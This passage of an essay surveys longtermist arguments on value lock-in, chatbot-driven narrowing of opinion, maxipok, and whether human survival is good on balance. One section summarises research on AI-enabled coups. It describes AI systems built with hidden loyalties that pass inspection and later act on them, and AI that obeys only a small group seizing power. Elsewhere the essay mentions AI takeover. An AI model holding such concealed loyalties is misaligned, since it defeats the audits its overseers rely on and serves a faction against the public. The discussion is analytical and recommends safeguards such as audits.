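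These figures are about whether lock-in is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone will want it. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not change later, or perhaps most people would come to agree about what is good if they thought about it long enough. But the world's values might also stabilize without anyone planning it, if technology had stopped changing, people no longer died, and AI systems served any goal equally well.

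They give a more general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A yearly chance of one in a thousand comes to more than 99% over 5,000 years. This assumes that the chance does not fall over time, but a safeguard that lowered it and kept it low would itself be a kind of lock-in.

### Immortal rulers, designed successors and divided space

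In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes several other ways early events could determine what happens much later. He doubts that "lock-in" is the best word because it suggests that nobody can get out, whereas some of the most worrying cases involve rulers who could change their society at any time but never will.

One way rulers could make their values permanent is by staying alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that stopped ageing might also keep biological rulers in power, though they could not fill these posts with copies of themselves.

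Values could also become permanent if people designed their successors to hold them. Most future minds may be digital, and their makers could choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed never to want to rebel. MacAskill sees a similar danger even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when an older generation dies and a new one grows up with better ideas. If moral progress also works like this, a well-meaning society could end it by making its children share its values. With the right technology, people might even make their own values permanent. A religious believer, for example, could choose to become incapable of doubt.

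Space settlement could make values permanent without anyone dominating everyone else. If several groups settle different star systems, and each can defend its own against a much richer attacker, the first division of space could last indefinitely. Forethought gives several reasons defenders might have this advantage. The distances are enormous, attackers would have to hit particular targets across light years, defenders could surround themselves with protective dust clouds, and they could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

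Much would then depend on how star systems were first divided. A first-come rule would favor whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favor the richest. The division might happen quite early, because launching spacecraft takes little energy by cosmic standards. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Competition could start nearer Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the first country or company to exploit the resources of space might gain roughly a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth, and could then outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Forethought suggests delaying large-scale settlement to keep options open.

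The claim that defenders would have the advantage is a guess about weapons that nobody has built. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. Secure borders would let the first owners of space keep their territory but wouldn't stop them from changing their minds, so their values would be permanent only if something else kept those values from changing. In principle, the owners could even trade star systems or give them away. MacAskill replies that the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

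### How ten years of power could become permanent

A ruler does not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". In Forethought's version, the dictator reaches AGI during the second period and uses it to make the regime permanent.

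The chain is less reliable than it may sound, because the regime has to survive every period. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the regime has a 90% chance of getting through each. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, its chance of still being in power is only 35%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves with every period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting through all of them, however many there are. Short-term power leads to permanent power only if the rulers' risk of losing it falls fast enough, which is what AGI is supposed to make possible.

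Rulers would have an ordinary motive for trying to make their values permanent. Whatever they value, they can promote it better if they stay in power, and if they no longer expect to die, they can enjoy the benefits of power for much longer. MacAskill points to a long history of attempts to eliminate rival beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, the Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

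Estimates of the likelihood of lock-in vary widely, partly because they cover different outcomes. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Forethought considers lock-in of any kind, good or bad, at least as likely this century as extinction. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humans.

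### Signs in the present

A ruler who wants to start such a chain has to gain power first. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss how a small group might use AI to seize it. Coups have always needed many people to join in, or at least to do nothing. Leaders might replace those people with AI systems that obeyed only them. Developers might build secret loyalties into military systems that would pass every inspection and act on those loyalties later. A few officials might have sole access to AI that was better than any human at planning, persuasion or hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing systems for hidden loyalties and giving more than one party access to the most capable ones. Their argument is about what more advanced AI would allow, so it cannot rest on past cases. But it identifies a stage at which outsiders could still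 intervene, before loyal AI systems had replaced everyone whose refusal might stop a coup.

Values might also narrow without anyone seizing power. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this could happen through chatbots. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, and developers then train new models on what those users write. A user who tells a chatbot something may later hear it back, mixed with other people's opinions, and mistake it for independent evidence. The user then counts the same belief twice, and the next model learns it with more confidence.

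Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate some unknown quantity. The people keep making noisy measurements of it, but they talk only to the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means taking a belief to be as reliable as its holder claims. If

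(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the probability that the group ever settles on the truth is zero, however many measurements its members make. Below the threshold, the group is certain to find the truth in the end. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both weights are only 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This makes lock-in look easy, but Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger crowd. The model also leaves out everything that people learn from one another.

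They then simulated the process with 100 artificial agents. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played all the agents and the authority they consulted. The agents believed the authority was an expert, but it was summarising their own views. Their starting opinions came from a Reddit forum and covered four subjects, including population decline and American campaign finance. On all four, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion and stayed there. This shows that the loop can remove disagreement among language models instructed to trust the authority, but it is weak evidence of how far people would trust it.

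Qiu and colleagues also examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with older versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts people brought up, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The results were more consistent around the dates when one version of a model replaced another, with the trend in diversity turning downwards after all three changes they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures showed a loss, though only two were statistically significant.

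Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that they do not know why the drops occurred. People may have started to use the new versions for different tasks, and someone who raises fewer moral topics with a chatbot has not necessarily changed their morals. The study also defines lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persisting, which is much weaker than the lock-in that matters for the far future. Nothing in the study indicates that this dominance would last for a thousand years. If chatbots do make people more alike, the concern is perhaps that fewer competing values would remain when more permanent mechanisms arrived.

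### Reasons to doubt that values can be made permanent

MacAskill argues that past change is a poor guide to the future if its causes are about to disappear. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot. He is replying to many people who care about the long term, who think the effects of almost anything we do will eventually fade, except extinction, which is irreversible. In their view, empires, wars and revolutions seem decisive at the time, but later events overtake them.

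The analogy assumes that society will stabilise, which is what the sceptic doubts. It does show that a long period of instability could be followed by permanence. But Finnveden and colleagues list only the four causes of change they could identify, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

On the sceptical view, only the end of civilisation has predictable long-term effects. If AI systems took over and killed everyone, an AI civilisation would probably remain, and a sceptic could not say that it would be worse in the long run than a human one. Preventing an AI takeover would then have no special long-term importance, though many sceptics consider it a priority. Forethought concludes that such scepticism supports working to prevent the end of civilisation descended from humans, but not working on existential risk as a whole, which includes lasting misrule.

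The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that living forever does not stop anyone's values from changing. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but they change what they want, and individual people do so within one lifetime. Software does not die either, but it goes out of date and stops working properly. Hanson doubts that an AGI would store its values separately, where learning could not affect them. Finnveden and colleagues have an answer, since they designed their system of resets and comparisons for the case in which learning does affect values. A firm has no such system because it cannot regularly bring back its founders to ask whether it is still following their wishes.

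But someone must still decide to keep consulting the original. If the founders are alive and in charge, they may change their minds and switch the safeguards off. If they have handed control to machines, the safeguards depend on those machines already being loyal. The checks can make a loyal institution more stable, but they cannot make an institution loyal. Hanson's objection therefore seems strongest against the claim that immortality is enough to make values permanent, and weaker when applied to an institution that has aligned its systems and wants to stay as it is.

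Hanson also doubts that one power will take over. He finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings who go on competing. The only scenario he thinks comes close to producing a single ruler is an AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill believes that even a small lead, perhaps held by a country or an alliance, could become decisive if AI made technology advance faster and faster. He also argues that rival states could lock in an agreement by building AI systems to enforce it. Hanson points out that competition might even produce lasting values that nobody chose, if it always rewards the same ones.

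Alien civilisations would bring competition back. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to meet them in about a billion years, so he says "forever" is not really at issue. Finnveden and colleagues agree that contact might end lock-in if attackers have the advantage in space. But they count values that last for millions of years as locked in if those values substantially affect how good the long-term future is, and a regime without competition for a billion years could do a great deal of harm.

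People may also never be able to control AGI. Finnveden and colleagues respond that if they can't, rule by AI systems with goals nobody intended is more likely than a world that humans still run and that keeps changing as before. This weakens the case for expecting a permanent human dictatorship, but it gives no reason to expect a good future, since the AI systems' goals might not include human welfare at all.

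AGI may also be a long way off. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives this century. A later date would give people more time to prepare, but it would not make lock-in any less feasible once AGI existed. If MacAskill is right about how short-term power can lead to long-term power, the outcome might also depend on who had already gained power by then.

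### Locking in good values

All of these mechanisms could also make good values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to permanently protect basic human rights or ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some stability may even be necessary to prevent worse lock-in later, because a dictator could take over a society that stays open to every kind of change. They think the best arrangement might be an institution that can be changed only in a few approved ways, such as through democratic votes and moral reflection. MacAskill suggests that if the United States reached superintelligence first and the institutions that followed were based on liberal ideas, the people who wrote its Constitution would have shaped the long-term future in a direction they would have liked.

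In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a lock-in paradox, in which people would have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in a whole set of values. He would like humanity to become safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, debating what is good before it does anything irreversible. Hanson thinks this could be dangerous because an authority strong enough to protect such a debate, and to stop countries from competing in the meantime, might also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. Caplan similarly argues that setting up a world government to protect against global catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

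## What human survival is worth when bad futures are counted

If permanent misrule is possible, humanity could survive and still achieve very little, or even bring about a future worse than none. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people who want to do good impartially should make existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. This covers the worst kinds of misrule, but the rule counts every other future, from the mediocre to the superb, as an "OK outcome".

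Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that following maxipok strictly is a mistake. Some actions could make a surviving civilisation permanently better or worse while hardly changing the risk of catastrophe, and a strict follower would ignore that effect.

### Separating risk from quality

Forethought splits the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where catastrophe is worth zero. The action is x, and b is a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money available. The action then changes the expected value of the future by

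(P(x) − P(b)) × K(b) + P(x) × (K(x) − K(b)).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

In the bioweapons example, a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently reduces all later value by 5%. Suppose survival without the government is worth 1. The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, but under maxipok the government is still the better choice because only the existential impact counts. A permanent loss of 1% would bring the total to zero, so in this example it is exactly as bad as a 1% risk of extinction.

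How much we could gain by raising the chance of survival, or by improving the futures in which we survive, depends on how well things are likely to go anyway. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the future's expected value would be 8% of the best. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. This compares only the room for improvement, and it may be far easier to remove a percentage point of risk than to add a percentage point of quality, particularly when people disagree about what makes a future good.

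### Futures that are all or nothing

Maxipok would still be good advice if surviving futures hardly differed in value. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. Forethought calls the strong version of this idea Dichotomy: humanity's effect on the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high figure, and nothing we do can bring about anything in between.

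Given Dichotomy, maxipok follows from two modest assumptions. The first is that people can change the probability of ending up in the bad group, and the second is that differences within each group are tiny compared with the gap between the two groups. An action could then do a great deal of good only by making catastrophe less likely.

Dichotomy seems false at first, because a permanent dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between. But there are three serious arguments for it.

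### Whether decent societies drift towards the best one

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, much as a planet's gravity pulls in only the objects that come close enough. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might eventually achieve 90%.

One reason to expect this is that wealth might make people more moral. Most people soon have enough for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more people. Suppose a person gets log(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves, and 0.001 × y from spending y on moral causes. They spend their first thousand units of wealth on themselves. After that, spending another unit on themselves would add less than 0.001 units of satisfaction, so they spend the rest on moral causes. A person with a million units gives away 99.9%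 of them, despite caring very little about morality. Future people could be far richer than this, so even weak moral motives might determine how they use nearly all their resources.

Forethought replies that some selfish wants don't level off either. People might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems just to have them. Someone who only wants to be the richest person alive will stop wanting more once they are, but if a million people want this, their combined demand has no limit. Moral motives can also be mistaken. A believer might use a galaxy's resources to build temples to a god who doesn't exist. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded.

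Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether most powerful people might come to hold the right moral view and act on it. People already agree widely about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. For example, a life designed for pure pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who values satisfied desires would think it nearly worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so even if their views are close now, they may end up far apart after much more reflection.

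Past moral progress is encouraging but hard to interpret. History produced our values, so we would probably think it had been moving towards them whatever they were. Some progress also happened because people who suffered from an injustice organised against it. Not every victim can do that, including the chickens that humans kill at a rate of about 200 million a day.

The argument for convergence is stronger for people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If they shared all their evidence and arguments, they might well end up with similar moral beliefs. Advisers far more intelligent than humans could help by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But the argument applies only to people with that open-ended aim. Someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows can agree on every fact and still want different things.

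### Whether goodness has a low ceiling

Dichotomy might also be true because a near-best future is easy to reach. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them free and very happy. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. It is hard to believe that another future could be so much better that it would be worth trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

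A theory can capture this intuition if the value of the world levels off as total wellbeing rises, never passing a ceiling. If the common-sense utopia is at 90% of the ceiling, filling the galaxy with similar societies can add at most a ninth to its value. A ceiling also prevents fanaticism about good outcomes, because no outcome can be good enough to make a minuscule chance of it better than a substantial good that is certain.

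The ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the world has not come near it already. If the world were already near the ceiling, there would be little left to gain from survival. A ceiling also makes the value of an action depend on how much good already exists elsewhere, which raises difficulties in a universe with many civilisations.

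Bad futures pose a more serious problem. Forethought imagines a solar system whose resources all go to keeping vast numbers of beings in excruciating pain. Making this future ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, even though making a utopia ten times larger may not seem to make it ten times better. So there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. A view that sets such a limit implies that, once things are bad enough, it hardly matters if more people are tortured.

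If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, bad futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one of them milder may be the most valuable thing anyone can do. The case for survival also weakens. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one solar system's worth of happiness comes close to the upper limit, a universe filled with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of such a universe would then give human survival a negative expected value. The theory was adopted to stop tiny chances of enormous goods from dominating every decision, but it lets tiny chances of enormous evils dominate instead.

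Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even the common-sense utopia would be close to the best. They call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, so if a future is worth less than half as much as eutopia, an even chance of eutopia or early extinction is better than having that future for certain. They admit that this makes their view sound strange, because it implies that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful.

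Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ways in which a free and wealthy society could lose most of its potential value without noticing. It might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with good lives. It might own digital minds as property, or give them the vote and be permanently governed by them. It might devote itself to art and achievement when only happiness matters, or consist of contented machines when knowledge and friendship matter too. Either mistake would waste nearly all of its potential value. They suggest treating these considerations as factors that multiply. A future that scored 80% on each of ten factors would then have only about 11% of the possible value, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. If the factors added up instead, the same future would have 80%. Much therefore depends on whether one serious flaw reduces the value of everything else or only removes its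 own share.

### How far the best exceeds the rest

The third argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be far better than other likely uses. Forethought uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of matter or energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than what people would otherwise produce, a future devoted to it is enormously good, and any other future is worth almost nothing by comparison.

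The value of human survival depends on what future people are likely to make. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that alone doesn't show that the future will probably be worthless, because people don't choose among them at random. Carmakers, for example, produce working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

The evidence is mixed on whether some pleasures are vastly more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus,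 and pleasure may work similarly. Both patterns could hold if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others.

Forethought also poses a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Since three days is less than a thousandth of ten years, anyone who prefers the ten years is unlikely to think that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Evolution shaped human pleasure to serve reproduction, and an animal can lose far more in a minute than it can gain, which may be why terrible pain is easier to produce than great joy. Other minds might not have this limit. Forethought remains agnostic about the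 claim, which seems right given how little we know about minds unlike ours.

### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, some people might produce it while others do something else. If several groups divide up space, the future's value could be anywhere from almost zero to almost the maximum possible, depending on how much space the valorium-makers control. The same applies if only some societies drift towards the best form. Increasing the share of space held by a group with better values would then improve the future without averting any catastrophe.

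This argument is weaker if there are very many groups. With thousands of independent territories, good and bad ones would tend to average out, so most futures in which humanity survived until the division might have about the same total value. Preventing extinction before the division could then matter most. But even a predictable average could be improved. If the people who settled space had slightly better values, all the territories might be slightly better. Dichotomy excludes improvements of that sort.

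Division also creates opportunities for trade. Suppose one group wants to live traditionally near the Earth, and another wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where. If each owns half of everything, they can exchange nearby star systems for distant ones, and both may get most of what they want. Forethought thinks partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions. Thinking about such arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the expected value of a future in which humanity survives, from below 1% of what it might be to nearly 10%. He then settled on 5–10%.

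Trade helps less when groups want the same resources, or hate what the others would do with their share. It also gives unscrupulous groups a reason to make threats. For example, a group might threaten to create suffering unless others met its demands. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such extortion could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade. A divided universe therefore needs some protection against threats before anyone can rely on compromise.

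Uncertainty is another reason to doubt Dichotomy. Someone who gives some credence to an all-or-nothing distribution of value and some to a more even one should expect an average of the two, which includes many futures of intermediate value. A defender could reply that the all-or-nothing theory deserves more weight because more is at stake if it is true. This reply depends on how one compares amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do that and whether it is possible.

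Suppose ordinary good things are worth the same on every theory. Someone might be 90% confident that the best uses of resources are ten times as good as ordinary ones, 9% confident that they are a thousand times as good, and 0.9% confident that they are a hundred thousand times as good. Multiplying each figure by its probability gives 9, 90 and 900, so the least likely theory has the most influence. If this pattern continued, even more extreme theories would have more influence still, and the total would grow without limit unless confidence fell more than a hundredfold at each step. Forethought doubts that anyone's confidence could reasonably fall that fast, and concludes that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to those on which the best uses of resources are worth the most.

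### Whether the threshold decides the dispute

A defender of maxipok may think this is an objection to a stronger claim than anyone needs to make. In Forethought's precise version, any action that is near-best overall in the decisions that matter most for the long term must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Important exceptions would refute this claim. But a rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be useful, as long as it gives better advice than the alternatives people could realistically follow.

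The weaker claim might be that most lasting changes for the worse are very bad. If someone gains enough control to lock in the wrong values for civilisation permanently, the result may well be worth less than a tenth of what humanity would otherwise have achieved. Lock-in of this kind would already be an existential catastrophe, so under maxipok we should prevent it. The 5% loss in the world-government case could be real but unusual. On this view the disagreement is largely about how common moderate losses are and how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe.

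Lowering the threshold for an existential catastrophe brings the two sides closer. If a permanent loss of half the future's value counts as existential, maxipok covers many of the cases Forethought worries about, including a universe divided equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one. If every permanent loss counted, maxipok would cover all of them, but it would also treat a 1% loss like extinction and be useless for setting priorities.

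Whether a surviving future counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on what we compare it with. MacAskill estimates that survival is worth on average 5–10% of what it might be. If we compare surviving futures with the best feasible one, many count as catastrophes because they have lost most of humanity's potential, and maxipok would already require people to improve them. If we compare them with what we now expect, as Greaves does, a future of average value has lost nothing and counts as an OK outcome, even if it is mediocre.

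Forethought would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Extinction risks qualify, but so might setting the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for owning resources in space. Forethought recommends delaying permanent decisions where possible, for example by having major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and improving the decisions that cannot wait.

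Maxipok has a practical advantage over this approach, because rival powers can agree not to end the world without agreeing about what to do with it. Attempts to shape lasting values may look like attempts to seize power, and some of them will be. However, the wish to survive is widely shared, so other people will probably pay to prevent extinction anyway. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth more than $3 trillion. This estimate is only suggestive, because officials use the $10 million figure to compare small safety measures, and it was not designed to value preventing the loss of a whole country. Very few people would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use, so a little extra effort on that problem might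 achieve more.

### Whether survival is good on balance

An existential catastrophe can be worse than extinction, but both sides have so far mostly assumed that survival is worth more than extinction. The formula also leaves this possibility out, because it gives every catastrophe a value of zero. If permanent misrule filled space with miserable lives, an action that prevented extinction but made such misrule more likely could do enormous harm.

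In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether survival is good on balance. They add up the welfare of all sentient beings and focus on futures in which humanity settles space, since those contain most of the expected beings. They first assume that the universe would otherwise stay empty.

Extrapolating from the present doesn't make clear whether the future would be good overall. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but there are three or four times as many farmed land animals as humans, and most farmed animals live in factory farms. Wild insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least a hundred million to one, and most small animals die young and painfully. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, a future in which a civilisation like ours settled space is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons,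 but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Using the square root gives small animals far more influence on the total, because a brain with a million times as many neurons then counts only a thousand times as much. Changing other uncertain assumptions can also reverse the result.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument compares future people's values with the values we would hold after long and careful reflection. Future people's values might be parallel to those, so that they want what we would want; orthogonal, so that they care about things we would regard as neutral; or anti-parallel, so that they pursue what we would most want to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that parallel and orthogonal values are both likely but anti-parallel ones are not, because few of the things a civilisation might care about are the exact opposite of what we value, and most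 humans wish others well more often than they wish them harm.

Indifferent values can still be dangerous. People created factory farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer. A future civilisation might similarly create huge numbers of digital minds as tools and never consider whether they could feel anything. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that deliberate effort may matter more than such side effects. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on making minds as happy as possible, and each unit spent this way creates a thousand times as much happiness as a unit spent on other things creates accidental suffering. The happiness would then exceed the suffering by about ten to one. But a small group of sadists could cause a similarly disproportionate amount of suffering, so the argument works only if benevolence is considerably more common than malice and deliberately created happiness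 counts for as much as deliberately created suffering.

### Leaving the decision to future people

Someone who doubts that settling space would be good might still want humanity to survive, so that wiser descendants can decide. They can refrain if settlement looks bad to them, whereas extinction removes the choice forever. Philosophers and economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

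Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the argument but think the benefit is small, because it depends on who decides whether to settle space. Suppose settlement is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and staying at home is worth 0. If future people always choose correctly, the expected value of survival is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. But if settlement would be bad, that is probably because those in charge are cruel or indifferent, and such people would go ahead anyway. People decent enough to refrain for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well. If future people refrain in only one in ten of the bad cases, the expected value drops to 0.5 − 0.45, or 0.05.

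In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the future's value has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and +0.9, option value is 0.07. Refraining from settling space would also require everyone to cooperate, since a single group could start by itself. The option is therefore worth least under permanent misrule, where people might want it most but couldn't use it.

### Giving suffering more weight

The case for survival also depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Suppose a future has 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. That future is good on balance if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, but bad if it counts a hundred times as much. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, the ratio is irrelevant, and nearly any future with a large population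 will be bad.

Defenders of these views argue that treating happiness and suffering alike has unacceptable consequences. The total view ranks a world where everyone is blissfully happy below one where a vast population suffers nothing but agony, as long as the second world also contains enough lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Counting suffering ten times as much doesn't avoid it, because ten times as many barely good lives will restore the result. Avoiding it altogether requires holding that happiness can never outweigh some kinds of suffering. Many people would find that just as hard to accept, because a single week of torture could then make a civilisation of trillions of otherwise flourishing people bad overall.

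Suffering-focused critics also dispute Brauner and Grosse-Holz's predictions. The people who spread furthest through space may be those who most want to spread life, whatever its quality. A one-in-a-million chance that they would take wildlife to a million planets like Earth would add, in expectation, as many wild animals as live on Earth today. And if a good life requires freedom, friendship, knowledge and many other things all at once, while intense pain is bad by itself, then a civilisation that pays little attention to welfare is much more likely to produce serious evils than great goods.

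One response is that few people would go on living lives they found worse than nothing if they could end them. This may be true of free adults, but it doesn't cover farm animals, digital minds that can't switch themselves off, or people under a regime that prevents suicide.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that settling an otherwise empty universe is bad in expectation on a strongly suffering-focused view. Their positive conclusion is that efforts to reduce extinction risk are good in expectation once their other effects are counted. Measures against pandemics and nuclear war mostly prevent disasters that some people would survive. The survivors might have worse values or develop dangerous technology in a desperate race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such disasters does half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. Peace and cooperation should also make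 the worst futures less likely. Even on the most sceptical moral view they consider, they expect work against extinction to be about neutral, though they are very uncertain. This argument doesn't apply well to risks from AI, where complete extinction is more likely than a disaster from which humanity would recover.

The critics answer that anyone who mainly wants cooperation should promote it directly, and that people who share their values can do more by working to prevent the worst forms of future suffering. But they firmly reject trying to cause extinction. Violence would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray the many people who hold other moral views, and a failed attempt could leave a poorer and more brutal civilisation.

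## Whether other civilisations would take humanity's place

The case for survival so far rests on the assumption that space would stay empty if humans died out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider three possible successors: another species that evolves on Earth, extraterrestrials, and AI that humans built but failed to control. If a successor would settle the same space and use it well, human extinction would destroy less value than it seems to.

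### The replaceability argument

Many people who worry about extinction think that wellbeing in the far future matters as much as wellbeing now, and that wellbeing matters no matter who has it. The philosopher Peter Singer is known for arguing the second point about animals, and it seems to apply to beings from other planets too.

Suppose astronomers found a civilisation on a planet around a nearby star. Two civilisations would be very unlikely to arise so close together unless civilisations were common, so the galaxy would probably contain many. If humans died out, one of the others would probably settle the space that humans would have used. In Parfit's comparison of the two wars, another civilisation would then have a long future even after the war that killed every human.

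The argument can be put as a formula. Let H be the value that humans would create in the region they would otherwise settle, A the value that others would create by using all of that region, and c the share of it that they would eventually use. The net loss from human extinction is then

H − c × A.

If nobody knows what others will do, c is the share they can be expected to take. For example, an 80% chance that others take the whole region and a 20% chance that nobody does gives c = 0.8. If H is 1 and A is 0.5, the loss is then 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. If A is 1, the loss is 0.2. If A is 1.5, the loss is −0.2, which is a gain, because the newcomers' better use of the region more than makes up for the part they never reach. How A compares with H depends on what others would value, which is a separate question from whether they would come.

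The higher c is, the stronger the case for improving the future rather than only securing humanity's survival. Suppose A equals H. In an empty universe, raising humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points adds 0.1H. If c is 0.8, it adds only 0.02H, because other civilisations would replace most of the value lost if humanity died out. Making the human future 10% better adds 0.1H in both cases, if humanity is sure to survive.

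Gambling also looks better if other civilisations would replace humanity. Maxwell Tabarrok, quoted by Riché (2025) in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, concludes that if intelligent life is common, people with these moral views should accept riskier paths that have a higher expected value. For example, a technology might make the human future 10% better but have a 20% chance of killing everyone. In an empty universe, its expected value is 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.88, which is less than the 1 that humanity would get without it. If others would create 0.8 after human extinction, the expected value rises to 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.04, which is more than 1. The gamble would also put eight billion people at risk without asking them, a serious objection that the formula leaves out.

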